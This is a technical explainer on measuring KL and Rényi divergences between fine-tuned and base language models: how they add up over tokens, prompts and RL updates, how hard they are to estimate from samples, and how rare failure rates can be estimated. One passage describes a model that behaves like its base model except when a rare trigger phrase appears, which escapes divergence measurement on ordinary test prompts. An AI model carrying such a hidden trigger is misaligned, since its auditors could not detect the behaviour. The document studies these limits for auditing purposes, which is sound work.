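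The comparison favours pessimism because it used the best β for each case but a fixed, large n for best-of-n. A developer could avoid some of best-of-n's losses by tuning n, but would need gold rewards to do so.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the type of task also explains the small differences. When every answer is either right or wrong, an optimal policy can sample the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. Such a policy is a filter, so its average and largest likelihood ratios are equal, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage on tasks where quality varies by degree, such as grading whole proofs, but leave testing this to future work.

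## How do differences add up over tokens, prompts and training updates?

KL adds up exactly over the tokens of a response and over prompts, but Rényi divergences of order above 1 do not, because their total depends on which responses contain the large changes. Neither adds up over training updates, so the final model can be far from its base model even if each update is limited.

### From tokens to whole responses

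Because token probabilities multiply, a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging this sum over the fine-tuned model's responses gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ_t E_π[KL_t]

Here KL_t compares the two models' distributions for token t given the tokens before it (the prefix), averaged over prefixes weighted by their probability under the fine-tuned model. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves the rule for responses of different lengths by padding each finished response with repeated end markers up to the length limit, which adds nothing to the divergence.

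A Rényi divergence averages the product of the token ratios, raised to a power, and the average of a product is not usually the product of the averages. Suppose a response has two tokens and fine-tuning leaves the first token's distribution unchanged. After half of the first tokens, the fine-tuned model always chooses a second token that the base model chose 1.8% of the time, so the second token's divergence is 4 nats at every order. After the other half, the second token's distribution is also unchanged.

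The per-token values average 2 nats, which is the response-level KL. At order 2, the response-level exponential moment is ½·e⁴ + ½·1 = 27.8, so D_2 is 3.3 nats. D_∞ is 4 nats.

If the first token changes too, the response-level D_2 depends on which prefixes the later changes follow. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one first token, A, from 1% to 50% and scales the others down in proportion. This change alone gives a D_2 of 3.2 nats. If the 4-nat change in the second token follows A, the response-level D_2 is 7.2 nats. If it follows the other first tokens, D_2 is 3.7 nats. In both cases, the second change affects half of the fine-tuned model's responses, and KL is 3.6 nats.

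There is still an upper bound. For each order, take the largest per-token divergence after any prefix at each position, and add these maxima:

D_α(π‖π0) ≤ Σ_t max over prefixes of D_α,t

*Rényi Differential Privacy* gives this rule for a sequence of private computations in which each may depend on earlier results. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2020) proves a sharper version. Applied to text, it guarantees that the response-level D_α is at most B if the per-token divergences along every response add up to at most B.

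To prove this, let d_t be the divergence of order 1 + s at token t, given the prefix, and let w_t be that token's likelihood ratio. By definition, w_t^s has mean exp(s·d_t) under the fine-tuned model, given the prefix. Dividing w_t^s by exp(s·d_t) therefore gives a factor with mean 1 after every prefix, so the product of these factors has mean 1 over whole responses. Let w be the product of the w_t. If the d_t sum to at most B on every response, the mean of w^s is at most exp(sB), so the divergence of order 1 + s over whole responses is at most B.

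Both bounds can be very loose. Suppose that at each of 1,000 positions, one response in a million reaches a prefix where the next-token D_2 is 4 nats. No response reaches more than one such prefix, and the two models agree at all other prefixes. Adding the maxima gives 4,000 nats and the sharper bound gives 4 nats, but the true D_2 over whole responses is 0.05 nats.

Per-token divergences add up over a response when they are the same after every prefix. For example, a response might consist of 1,000 binary choices, each of which the base model makes at 50–50 and the fine-tuned model at 55–45. Each choice has a KL of 0.005 nats and a D_2 of 0.00995 nats, and the ratio of fine-tuned to base probability is at most 1.1. Over the whole response, KL is 5.0 nats and D_2 is 9.95 nats, so the coverage coefficient is about 21,000. The largest ratio for a whole response is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, although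 either model would practically never write the response with that ratio.

The log-ratio here is a sum of many small independent terms, so it's close to Gaussian, and D_2 is close to twice the KL divergence. Rényi divergences of different orders differ more when the large changes occur in only a few responses.

### How many tokens does reinforcement learning change?

To find where the changes fall, Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version used DAPO, a recipe with no KL penalty and a loose upper limit on each update. The other, SimpleRL, used tighter limits. Both fine-tuned models answered AIME 2024 competition problems, and the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' next-token distributions at every position.

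The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose again slightly near the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed many more positions.

Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the models to find out whether the few changed positions mattered. In the forward test, the base model wrote the response, but the fine-tuned model chose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the base model finished alone. The reverse test put base-model tokens into the fine-tuned model's responses. The table gives the number of swaps needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy, not counting swaps that left the token unchanged.

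| Problems | Model and direction | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL, forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL, reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO, forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO, reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
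| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL, forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL, reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO, forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO, reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain came from many token choices rather than one or two. The base-model tokens that made the fine-tuned model's answers wrong were mostly reasonable choices that a reader might consider interchangeable with the tokens they replaced.

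The chain rule explains part of the forward result. If the fine-tuned model generates the token wherever the per-token KL exceeds ε, the mixture's response-level KL from the fine-tuned model is at most ε times the expected number of unswapped tokens. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 unswapped tokens, the bound is 10 nats, too large to guarantee similar accuracy. The actual KL is usually much lower because most unswapped positions are far below the threshold. The experiments also used a Jensen–Shannon threshold, but that divergence adds up over tokens only in a modified form, which combines the two models using weights that depend on the prefix.

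Reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At high-divergence positions, the fine-tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave that token a probability below 1% in only about 5% of these cases for DAPO, and almost never for SimpleRL.

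A response can be very improbable even when each of its tokens is plausible. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of 20 of a response's 1,000 tokens from 20% to 80% each, regardless of the preceding tokens. The average KL per token is only 0.017 nats, but the response-level KL is 16.6 nats, D_2 is 23.6 nats and the largest probability ratio is about 10¹². If only 1% of responses contain these 20 changes, the response-level KL falls to 0.17 nats, while D_2 is still 19.0 nats. A histogram over token positions doesn't show whether changes are spread over all responses or concentrated in a few.

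The Jensen–Shannon divergence can also hide changes in rare tokens. Meng and colleagues chose it partly because it cannot exceed log 2, which stops extreme values from dominating the statistics. If one token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.0035 nats, below their cut-off of 0.01 for low-divergence tokens, while D_2 is 4.6 nats. Before comparing the models, they also usually kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of about 70%, which would normally remove such a token. The sparsity remained when they used estimates of the full distributions, but an average over positions is still a poor way to look for rare outputs.

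### Averaging over prompts

Fine-tuning doesn't change the distribution of prompts, so a prompt can be treated as a first token with the same distribution under both models. For KL, the average divergence over prompts equals the divergence between the joint distributions of prompts and responses. For D_2, there are at least three reasonable ways to summarize the divergence across prompts, and they can give very different values.

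Suppose D_2 is 10 nats for one prompt in 100 and zero for the rest.

- The mean over prompts is 0.1 nats.
- The joint value is log(0.99 + 0.01·e¹⁰) = 5.4 nats.
- The maximum is 10 nats.

The joint value is the right one for bounding average error. If a reward model's root-mean-square error over prompts and base-model responses is ε, its average error on the fine-tuned model's responses can reach ε·√(exp(5.4)), or about 15ε. Using the mean of 0.1 nats in the same formula would give 1.05ε, which is too low by a factor of 14. The maximum is the right one for a guarantee that covers every prompt, such as a ceiling on how often any request produces a dangerous answer. The mean describes a typical prompt only when the values are similar, and here 99 prompts in 100 have a value of zero.

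Using a high order does not reveal changes on prompts missing from the test set. Consider a model that behaves exactly like its base model unless the prompt contains a particular phrase. If no test prompt contains the phrase, the measured mean, joint value and maximum are all zero at every order. If one prompt in a million contains it, a random set of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and even then the divergence estimate is subject to sampling error. Even with the true prompt distribution, a D_2 of 10 nats on one prompt in a million adds only 0.02 nats to the joint value. The maximum would be 10 nats, but measuring it requires a test prompt that contains the phrase.

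### Limits between one policy and the next

During reinforcement learning, a model writes a batch of responses, called rollouts, and a trainer uses them to update the weights. The policy that wrote the rollouts, called the rollout policy, differs from the policy being updated for several reasons. Trainers usually make several updates from one batch. The generation and training software also round numbers differently, so even identical weights can give different probabilities. And in asynchronous systems, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains, the trainer keeps updating the policy while rollouts are still being written or waiting to be used. In one such system, different parts of a single response may come from different versions of the policy.

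Trainers correct for the difference with the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm, clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. When a token's ratio is outside the range, PPO drops that token's contribution to the update unless it would move the ratio back toward the range.

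Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO's clipping of the probability ratio is a poor limit for language models. The average of |ratio − 1| over tokens sampled from the rollout policy is twice the total variation distance, so PPO in effect estimates a divergence from a single sampled token. In their examples, PPO clips a token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, because the ratio is 100. It does not clip a token whose probability falls from 99% to 80%, a ratio of 0.81, although that probability changes about 19 times as much.

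The next table gives the Rényi divergence for each of these two changes, treating the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens together as a second. It also includes a rarer token for comparison.

| Change in the token's probability | Total variation | KL | D_2 | D_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| 99% to 80% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.54 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001% to 1% | 0.01 | 0.082 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

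The fall from 99% to 80% is a bigger change than the rise from 0.01% to 1% when measured by total variation, KL or D_2, as Qi and colleagues also say. Only D_∞ gives the opposite order. But the rarer token in the last row has by far the highest D_2, and a limit on total variation restricts its rise no more tightly than the first token's.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces the test on the ratio with a test on the total variation or KL between the two next-token distributions. The KL runs from the rollout policy to the current one, the opposite of the direction usually reported for fine-tuning. Storing full distributions would take too much memory, so DPPO either merges all tokens except the sampled one or keeps the 20 most probable and merges the rest. Merging cannot increase the divergence. The two versions performed similarly.

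In the theory behind DPPO, small differences build up quickly over a response. If the total variation is at most δ at every prefix and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the true improvement is at least the improvement estimated from the rollouts minus 2T(T − 1)δ², where T is the length limit in tokens. For 1,000 tokens, this deduction is below 0.1 only if δ is below about 0.0002. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates DPPO with a threshold of 0.2. At that value the deduction is about 80,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. A second bound uses the average total variation summed over a response and is tighter for long responses. The case for DPPO at practical settings is mostly experimental.

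For their main stability test, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods without a limit on the update drifted from their rollout policies and collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. A much simpler rule, which ignores tokens from poorly scored responses once their probability has fallen by 0.5 or more, also prevented the collapse. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition. In a test on another model, removing the ratio limits for tokens with a probability below 10% made training faster.

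So in these runs, large falls in the probability of common tokens caused the damage, and rises in the probability of rare tokens were often useful. The experiments measured training stability and performance on maths problems, but did not test for rare harmful outputs, which a developer might still want to limit.

The same trade-off appears with smooth penalties. Simple Policy Optimization subtracts a multiple of (ratio − 1)² for each token. On average this is a χ² penalty, with each token weighted by how far above or below average its response scored. Yao and colleagues object that rare tokens dominate this penalty. A 0.01 increase in a token's probability contributes 1 to χ² if the probability started at 0.0001, but only 0.0002 if it started at 0.5. Their alternative multiplies the penalty by the token's rollout probability, so that both increases are penalized equally. They report more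 stable and efficient training. The heavier penalty that χ² puts on rare outputs was an advantage when the aim was to limit reward-model error.

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) refines a different part of DPPO, the test for whether an update points away from the rollout policy. DPPO still bases this test on the sampled token's ratio, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose three tokens have rollout probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and current probabilities of 80%, 12% and 8%. Raising the second token moves its own ratio further from 1, but it reduces the KL because it takes probability from the first token, which has risen too far. The paper's mask calculates whether the next step would raise the KL and blocks only the steps that would. The calculation treats each token separately, although a real update combines the contributions of every token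 in the batch.

### Second-moment limits

*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) introduces Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO), which masks outlying tokens until an average over the tokens in a batch falls below a threshold. According to the formula in Ma (2025), *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO)*, the quantity averaged is the squared logarithm of the importance ratio, not the squared ratio. Zheng, Zhao and Chen describe M2PO as constraining the second moment of the importance weights, which suggests a limit on something close to D_2, because the second moment of the ratio would be 1 + χ².

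The mean squared log-ratio, χ² and twice the KL are nearly equal for small changes but very different for large ones. Ratios of 100 and 1/100 each contribute 21 to the squared log-ratio, but they contribute 9,801 and 0.98 respectively to χ². For model A, which raised the probability of a rare output from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the expected value of M2PO's measure is about one millionth. The χ² is about 1,000, so M2PO's constraint is not a substitute for a limit on D_2.

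It does seem to serve its actual purpose of learning from old rollouts. According to the project page for *Prosperity before Collapse*, models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters trained stably on data at least 256 updates old and matched the results of training on fresh data. Later work has tried other limits. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average score 1.4 points above M2PO's in one test with stale data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the instability to drift in the later parts of poorly scored responses, and filters those parts without calculating a second moment.

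Another method, GSPO, clips one ratio for the whole response after adjusting for its length. If the adjusted ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, a value of 1.005 over 1,000 tokens means the whole response has become about 147 times as likely.

### Small steps can cover a long distance

All of these limits compare the current policy with a recent one. By the next batch, the rollout policy has changed, and the limit is measured from the new one. If each of 50 rounds raises a token's probability by 20%, which PPO's usual range allows, the token ends up about 9,100 times as likely, so its probability could go from 0.01% to 91%. Repeated rounds of imitating successful samples can add up in the same way, because each round limits the χ² distance only from the policy before it.

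When each training update has a KL limit, the total KL from the starting policy can exceed the sum of those limits. Suppose each update shifts a Gaussian distribution and has a KL of 0.001 nats from the previous policy. KL grows with the square of the shift, so 100 updates in the same direction end 10 nats from the start, although their individual KLs sum to only 0.1. Updates at right angles to each other would end 0.1 nats away, and updates that cancel out would leave the KL at zero.

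Bun and Steinke, in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, show that the Gaussian case is the worst one under the strong condition that each of k steps satisfies D_α ≤ ρα at every order α above 1. The total then satisfies D_α ≤ k²ρα. They state this for datasets that differ in k people's records, but the argument works for any chain of distributions. Limits on D_∞ add up over steps, as they do over records in private training.

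No such formula exists if only the KL of each update is limited. Suppose a base model gives some output a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An update with a KL of 0.1 nats can raise this to 0.045%, and a second update of the same size can raise it to 3.1%. The KL from the base model is then 6.9 nats. Training would be very unlikely to find an output that rare, but the example rules out any bound on the total KL that depends only on the number of updates and the KL of each.

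In practice the distance grows. Meng and colleagues followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, through a DAPO run that clipped every update but had no KL penalty. On the final model's responses, divergence from the base model rose throughout training. It rose fastest at the positions that had already changed most (the top 5% and top 1%). A developer who wants to limit the total divergence has to compare the model with π0, as the KL penalty in RLHF does.

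## Can these divergences be estimated from samples?

KL is fairly easy to estimate, because each response adds only its log-ratio to the average. Rényi divergences of order 2 and above can depend almost entirely on a few responses with very large likelihood ratios, which a sample can easily miss. A sample can prove that such a divergence is large, but proving that it is small requires an assumption about responses outside the sample.

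### The direct estimate

A developer who can run both models estimates the divergences for a prompt as follows:

1. Sample n responses from the fine-tuned model.
2. Score each response under both models to get its log-ratio L.
3. For KL, average L. For D_α, average exp((α − 1)L), take the logarithm and divide by α − 1.

With many prompts, she also has to choose between the mean, joint and maximum values, which can differ greatly.

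This procedure fails on Model A, which raised the probability of a rare kind of output from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Its true KL is 0.0128 nats and its true D_2 is 6.91 nats.

| Responses sampled | Chance of missing the rare output | D_2 estimate if missed | D_2 estimate if seen once | KL estimate if seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | −0.001 | 9.2 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 37% | −0.001 | 6.9 | 0.0128 |
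| 10,000 | 0.005% | −0.001 | 4.6 | 0.0004 |

If the sample misses the rare output, the KL estimate is also −0.001. That estimate has the wrong sign but is off by only 0.014 nats, which rarely matters in practice. The D_2 estimate is off by 6.9 nats, and there is no sign of the error in the sample.

The sample average of exp((α − 1)L) is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. Across samples of 100 responses from model A, the D_2 estimate averages 0.88 nats.

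The noise in an estimate of one order depends on a higher order. The relative variance of the estimated exponential moment is

[exp(2(α − 1)(D_(2α−1) − D_α)) − 1]/n

so the error in D_2 depends on D_3, and the error in D_10 depends on D_19. For model A at order 2, the relative variance is about 1,000/n, and estimating D_2 to within about 0.1 nats takes 100,000 responses.

D_2 can be much harder to estimate than KL, even when the log-ratio is Gaussian. Suppose KL is 10 nats, so D_2 is 20 nats. With 1,000 responses, the KL estimate has a standard error of 0.14 nats. But half of the order-2 moment comes from responses with a log-ratio above 30, and the fine-tuned model produces only about four of these per million responses. Most sets of 1,000 responses contain none, so the D_2 estimate is usually too low.

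### Sampling from the base model

A developer can also write the same moments as averages over the base model's responses, but samples from the base model are even less likely to include the responses that most affect those averages. For model A, seeing the rare output once takes about a thousand responses from the fine-tuned model, but about a billion from the base model.

Sometimes there is no fine-tuned model to sample from. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective, for example, has probabilities proportional to π0·exp(r/β), and its normalising constant Z is usually unknown. A developer can still draw n base-model responses, give each a weight v proportional to exp(r/β), scale the weights to sum to 1, and estimate KL as

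Σ v_i log(n·v_i)

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the expected value of this estimate exceeds the true KL by less than log 2 (0.69 nats) at every sample size. The proof does not require bounded likelihood ratios or finite moments beyond KL itself. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

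The bound limits only overestimation. The estimate from n responses can never exceed log n, so with a million responses it is at most 13.8 nats, however large the true KL is. If the target is model A and the developer draws 1,000 base-model responses, all the weights are equal and the estimate is exactly zero in all but about one in a million such samples.

The result is more useful for soft best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base model and returns response i with probability v_i. Phan and colleagues prove that the KL of this policy from the base model is at most the expected value of the estimate, and at most the KL of the ideal policy it approximates. A developer can therefore use the rewards alone to bound the divergence of the policy she actually runs. In tests on small artificial distributions, averaging the estimate over 16 repetitions was enough for a reliable upper bound,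 and averaging over 64 tracked the expected value closely. An upper bound is possible because the policy cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the base model.

### Exact sums over the vocabulary

The direct estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the sample. The estimate in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses the probabilities of every possible next token. It calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response and adds up the values. By the chain rule, the expected value of this sum is the KL between the two models. The sum is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the direct estimate.

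They tested it on GPT-2, an early language model that they had trained to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, the direct estimate was 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and the estimate using exact sums was 6.76 ± 0.11 nats. With ten responses per prompt, the errors fell to 0.05 and 0.03 respectively.

Many training libraries use a different correction, which adds 1/w − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero over the fine-tuned model's responses and makes every contribution nonnegative. But its variance is χ²(π0‖π), the chi-squared divergence in the other direction, which is huge if fine-tuning has nearly eliminated a common response. In the GPT-2 test, the corrected estimate was 6.28 ± 2.54 nats. The worst cases were prompts for which the original model often wrote negative reviews, and numerical errors also made the average wrong.

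The exact sums also helped when Amini and colleagues used them during training. They trained 18 models with each method at various values of β, and 76% of the models with the best combinations of reward and KL were trained with the exact sums. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact sums to train a Norwegian model. It calls the direct estimate "very rough and ill-behaved" and reports that the exact sums add almost no computation.

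Rényi divergences do not add up over tokens, but a similar method works for exponential moments. Let w_t be the likelihood ratio of token t and let d_t be the exact next-token divergence of order 1 + s. Choose each token with probability proportional to π·w_t^s, instead of π, and record exp(s·d_t) at each position. The product of the recorded values averages E_π[w^s] over responses generated this way, because

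π·w_t^s = (new probability of the token) × exp(s·d_t)

at every position. The new distribution favours tokens whose probability rose, so it seeks out the responses that the direct estimate tends to miss.

How well this works depends on where the change is. Suppose every response from model A reaches a point where one particular token would start the rare output. The vocabulary sum at that point includes the token's rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand, so a single sampled response gives both KL and D_2 exactly. Now suppose one response in 1,000 opens with an unusual phrase under both models. After this phrase, the fine-tuned model always continues with dangerous text that the base model would produce there one time in a million. KL and D_2 are almost the same as before, but the change shows up only in responses that open with the phrase, and a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37%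 chance of including none of them.

### The shape of the tail

If the sample does contain some large ratios, their distribution indicates how far to trust the estimate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) presents a widely used check for reweighted samples. The check fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest S/5 or 3√S of the S ratios, whichever is fewer (about 95 ratios for 1,000 responses). The fit gives an estimate, k̂, of the shape parameter k, which is larger for heavier tails. When k is above zero, the probability of a ratio above t falls roughly as t^(−1/k), so only moments of order below 1/k are finite.

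| Shape statistic | Behaviour of reweighted averages |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | finite variance, but increasingly noisy |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | infinite variance, but usable after smoothing |
| 0.7 to 1 | too slow to converge to be practical |
| 1 or more | the ratios have no finite mean |

The smoothing replaces the largest ratios with the values expected under the fitted distribution, which reduces noise but adds some bias. Vehtari and colleagues recommend warning the user when k̂ exceeds 0.7.

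The same statistic shows which Rényi divergences are finite. If the ratios come from base-model responses, D_α is finite for α below 1/k. If they come from fine-tuned responses, where large ratios are more common, it is finite for α below 1 + 1/k. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed rewards and β = 2, k is 1/2 under the base model and 1 under the fine-tuned model. Both values imply that the divergence becomes infinite at α = 2, which matches the earlier result.

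The requirement on the tail shape k tightens quickly as the order α rises. Raising a ratio to the power α − 1 multiplies its k by α − 1, so the direct estimate of D_2 has finite variance only if the ratio's k is below 1/2, and the estimate of D_10 only if it is below 1/18. The developer should therefore run the check on w^(α−1), the quantity she is averaging. Vehtari and colleagues similarly advise checking both the ratio alone and the ratio multiplied by the function of interest.

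A tail fit extrapolates from the ratios in the sample, so it can't detect a separate group of responses that the sample missed. When a sample from model A lacks the rare output, all of its ratios are equal and there is no tail to fit. The smoothing doesn't help, because it never raises a ratio above the largest one observed.

### Estimating from text alone

An outside auditor may be able to collect responses from both models without seeing their probabilities. Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, derive a formula for this case. For orders above 1 and any bounded function g that assigns a number to each response,

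D_α ≥ α/(α − 1)·log E_π[exp((α − 1)g)] − log E_π0[exp(αg)]

The two sides are equal when g is the log-ratio L, if L is bounded. The auditor uses a neural network as g and trains it to make the right-hand side as large as possible on the two samples.

Birrell and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the true divergence as the number of samples and the size of the network grow. But the sample size they prove sufficient includes a factor of e^(4αB), where B is the largest value the network can output. To represent model A's log-ratio, B must be at least 13.8, which makes the factor about 10⁴⁸ at order α = 2. This is a worst-case figure, and real problems may need far fewer samples.

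Their experiments are discouraging for the orders that matter here. On 5,000-dimensional data generated from two four-dimensional Gaussian distributions, the method estimated low-order divergences well but failed to converge at order 0.9 and for KL. They describe orders above 1 as "even more challenging".

Better networks cannot overcome the limit proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018). A lower bound on KL computed from n samples of the base distribution cannot reliably exceed about log n if it has to hold for every pair of distributions, even if the other distribution is fully known. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version for samples from both distributions, in which a lower bound that is valid with probability 1 − δ is at most log n with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

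An auditor who sees only the text of n responses from each model can't reliably certify a divergence above log n. Suppose the base model were replaced by a mixture that draws each response from the fine-tuned model with probability 1/n and from the original base model otherwise. For n of at least 2, there is at least a 25% chance that n samples from the mixture include no draws from the fine-tuned model, in which case they look exactly like samples from the original base model. But the fine-tuned model is at most n times as likely as the mixture to give any response, so its KL, D_2 and D_∞ from the mixture are all at most log n. A lower bound that often exceeded log n for the original base model would therefore often be wrong for the mixture. With 10,000 responses from each model, the limit is about 9.2 nats at any order.

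### What a sample can prove

Access to the probabilities removes this limit for lower bounds. If a developer finds a single response with likelihood ratio R, D_∞ is at least log R. This requires no statistical estimation, because the developer can compute both probabilities. The response can come from anywhere, including a deliberate search. But a large ratio is not necessarily alarming. If KL is 10 nats, responses from the fine-tuned model have an average log-ratio of 10, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000, and many of them may be ordinary.

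A single response gives little information about a finite-order divergence such as D_2, because a long text has a tiny probability under either model. A useful lower bound requires the total probability of a whole kind of response. If that kind has probability p under the fine-tuned model and q under the base model, then by the data processing inequality D_α is at least the two-outcome divergence between p and q. A developer who measures both frequencies can account for sampling error by using a lower confidence limit for p and an upper one for q.

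Measuring q by counting takes many samples. Suppose 10,000 responses from model A contain ten of the rare kind, and 10,000 from the base model contain none. At 95% confidence for each limit, model A's rate p is at least 5.4 in 10,000 and the base model's rate q is at most 3 in 10,000. These limits guarantee only that D_2 is at least 0.0002 nats.

Defining the group by its likelihood ratio avoids sampling from the base model at all. Let p_R be the probability that a fine-tuned response has a ratio of at least R, which is the coverage profile at R. Rearranging the earlier exponential-moment bound on the coverage profile gives

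D_α ≥ log R − log(1/p_R)/(α − 1)

If a developer sets R to a million in advance, the same ten responses give a 95% lower confidence bound of 6.3 nats on D_2, close to the true value of 6.9. A developer who chooses R after looking at the ratios needs a stricter confidence limit.

Sampling gives no comparable upper bound. If 1,000 fine-tuned responses all have ratios near 1, the developer can be 95% confident that any particular kind of output missing from the sample makes up less than 0.3% of what the model writes. But if the model writes a missing kind 0.3% of the time, with a ratio of a million, D_2 is about 8 nats. KL would be only about 0.04 nats, but the sample doesn't give an upper bound on KL either. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring string of tokens with a log-probability of −1,340 under a base model. A fine-tuned model that wrote it 0.3% of the time would have a KL of about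 4 nats.

An upper bound requires knowledge from outside the sample, such as a cap on the ratio. If no ratio exceeds M, then with 95% confidence, responses with ratios higher than any in a sample of n add at most about 3M/n to the order-2 moment. If M is a million, keeping this addition below 0.01 takes 300 million responses. When the sampling method imposes a small cap, as best-of-n and quantilizers do, that cap bounds the divergence of every order without any sampling.

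### Estimating the rate of a known failure

Developers often care more about one kind of failure than about the divergence itself. If safety training has made that failure rare, counting it directly is slow, and finding none in a test gives only an upper limit on its rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates such rates by making the failure common and extrapolating back. In its running example, a model should compare two secret tokens with a function whose running time reveals nothing about them. The model fails if it uses a plain equality test, which can leak information through its timing. About 2,000 responses from each model usually contain no failures.

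ALE has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** Sample each token with probability proportional to π0·(π0/π)^a. Setting a = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and a = 0 gives the base model. Positive values move further in the same direction, which should make the failure more common than it was before safety training.
2. **Locate.** Find a value of a at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate is still rising in a straight line.
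3. **Estimate.** Draw 1,024 responses at that value, label each one as a failure or not, and extend the line back to the base and fine-tuned models.

The second step uses KL to avoid labelling. At each of several values of a, ALE samples responses (usually 128) and estimates the amplified model's KL from the base model by summing exact token divergences. It then treats all of this KL as coming from the rise in failures and uses the two-outcome formula to convert each KL value into a rough failure rate. The formula also requires the base model's failure rate q, which is unknown. But if every response fails, the two-outcome KL is log(1/q), so the level at which KL stops rising gives a rough value for q. That value is too low if amplification also changes which failures appear. ALE uses these rough rates only to choose a.

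Plotting failure rates against KL made the curves for six fine-tuned versions of the same model roughly coincide over four orders of magnitude, although the same value of a affected the versions very differently. KL works here because amplification pushes mostly towards one known failure on one prompt. KL would not reveal an unknown failure among many other changes.

The third step needs only one labelled batch because the token probabilities also give the slope of the line. ALE calculates how fast the log-probability of each failed response changes with a, and the average over the failures is the slope of the log failure rate. In the running example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at a = 4.5, and this batch gave both the failure rate and the slope there. Measuring the base and fine-tuned rates directly took a few hundred thousand responses.

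Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from short expressions and 12 from complete functions. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the rates, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4.

A second estimate reweights the same labelled batch and does not assume a straight line. It works well if the amplified model fails in the same ways as the model of interest. The table gives the ratio of each estimate to the direct count for six of the function tests. Coverage is the share of the directly counted failures whose exact code also appeared among the amplified failures.

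| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| YAML loading, step 8 | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| YAML loading, step 9 | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Regular expressions, later | 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Key size, earlier | 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

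When coverage is low, reweighting can be wrong by a factor of up to about 80, and its error bars don't reflect this because they can't account for failures missing from the batch. Extrapolation is more reliable in that case, though it underestimated one rate by a factor of eight. When coverage is high, reweighting is better. A developer can't tell which case applies, because measuring coverage requires the direct counts that ALE is meant to avoid.

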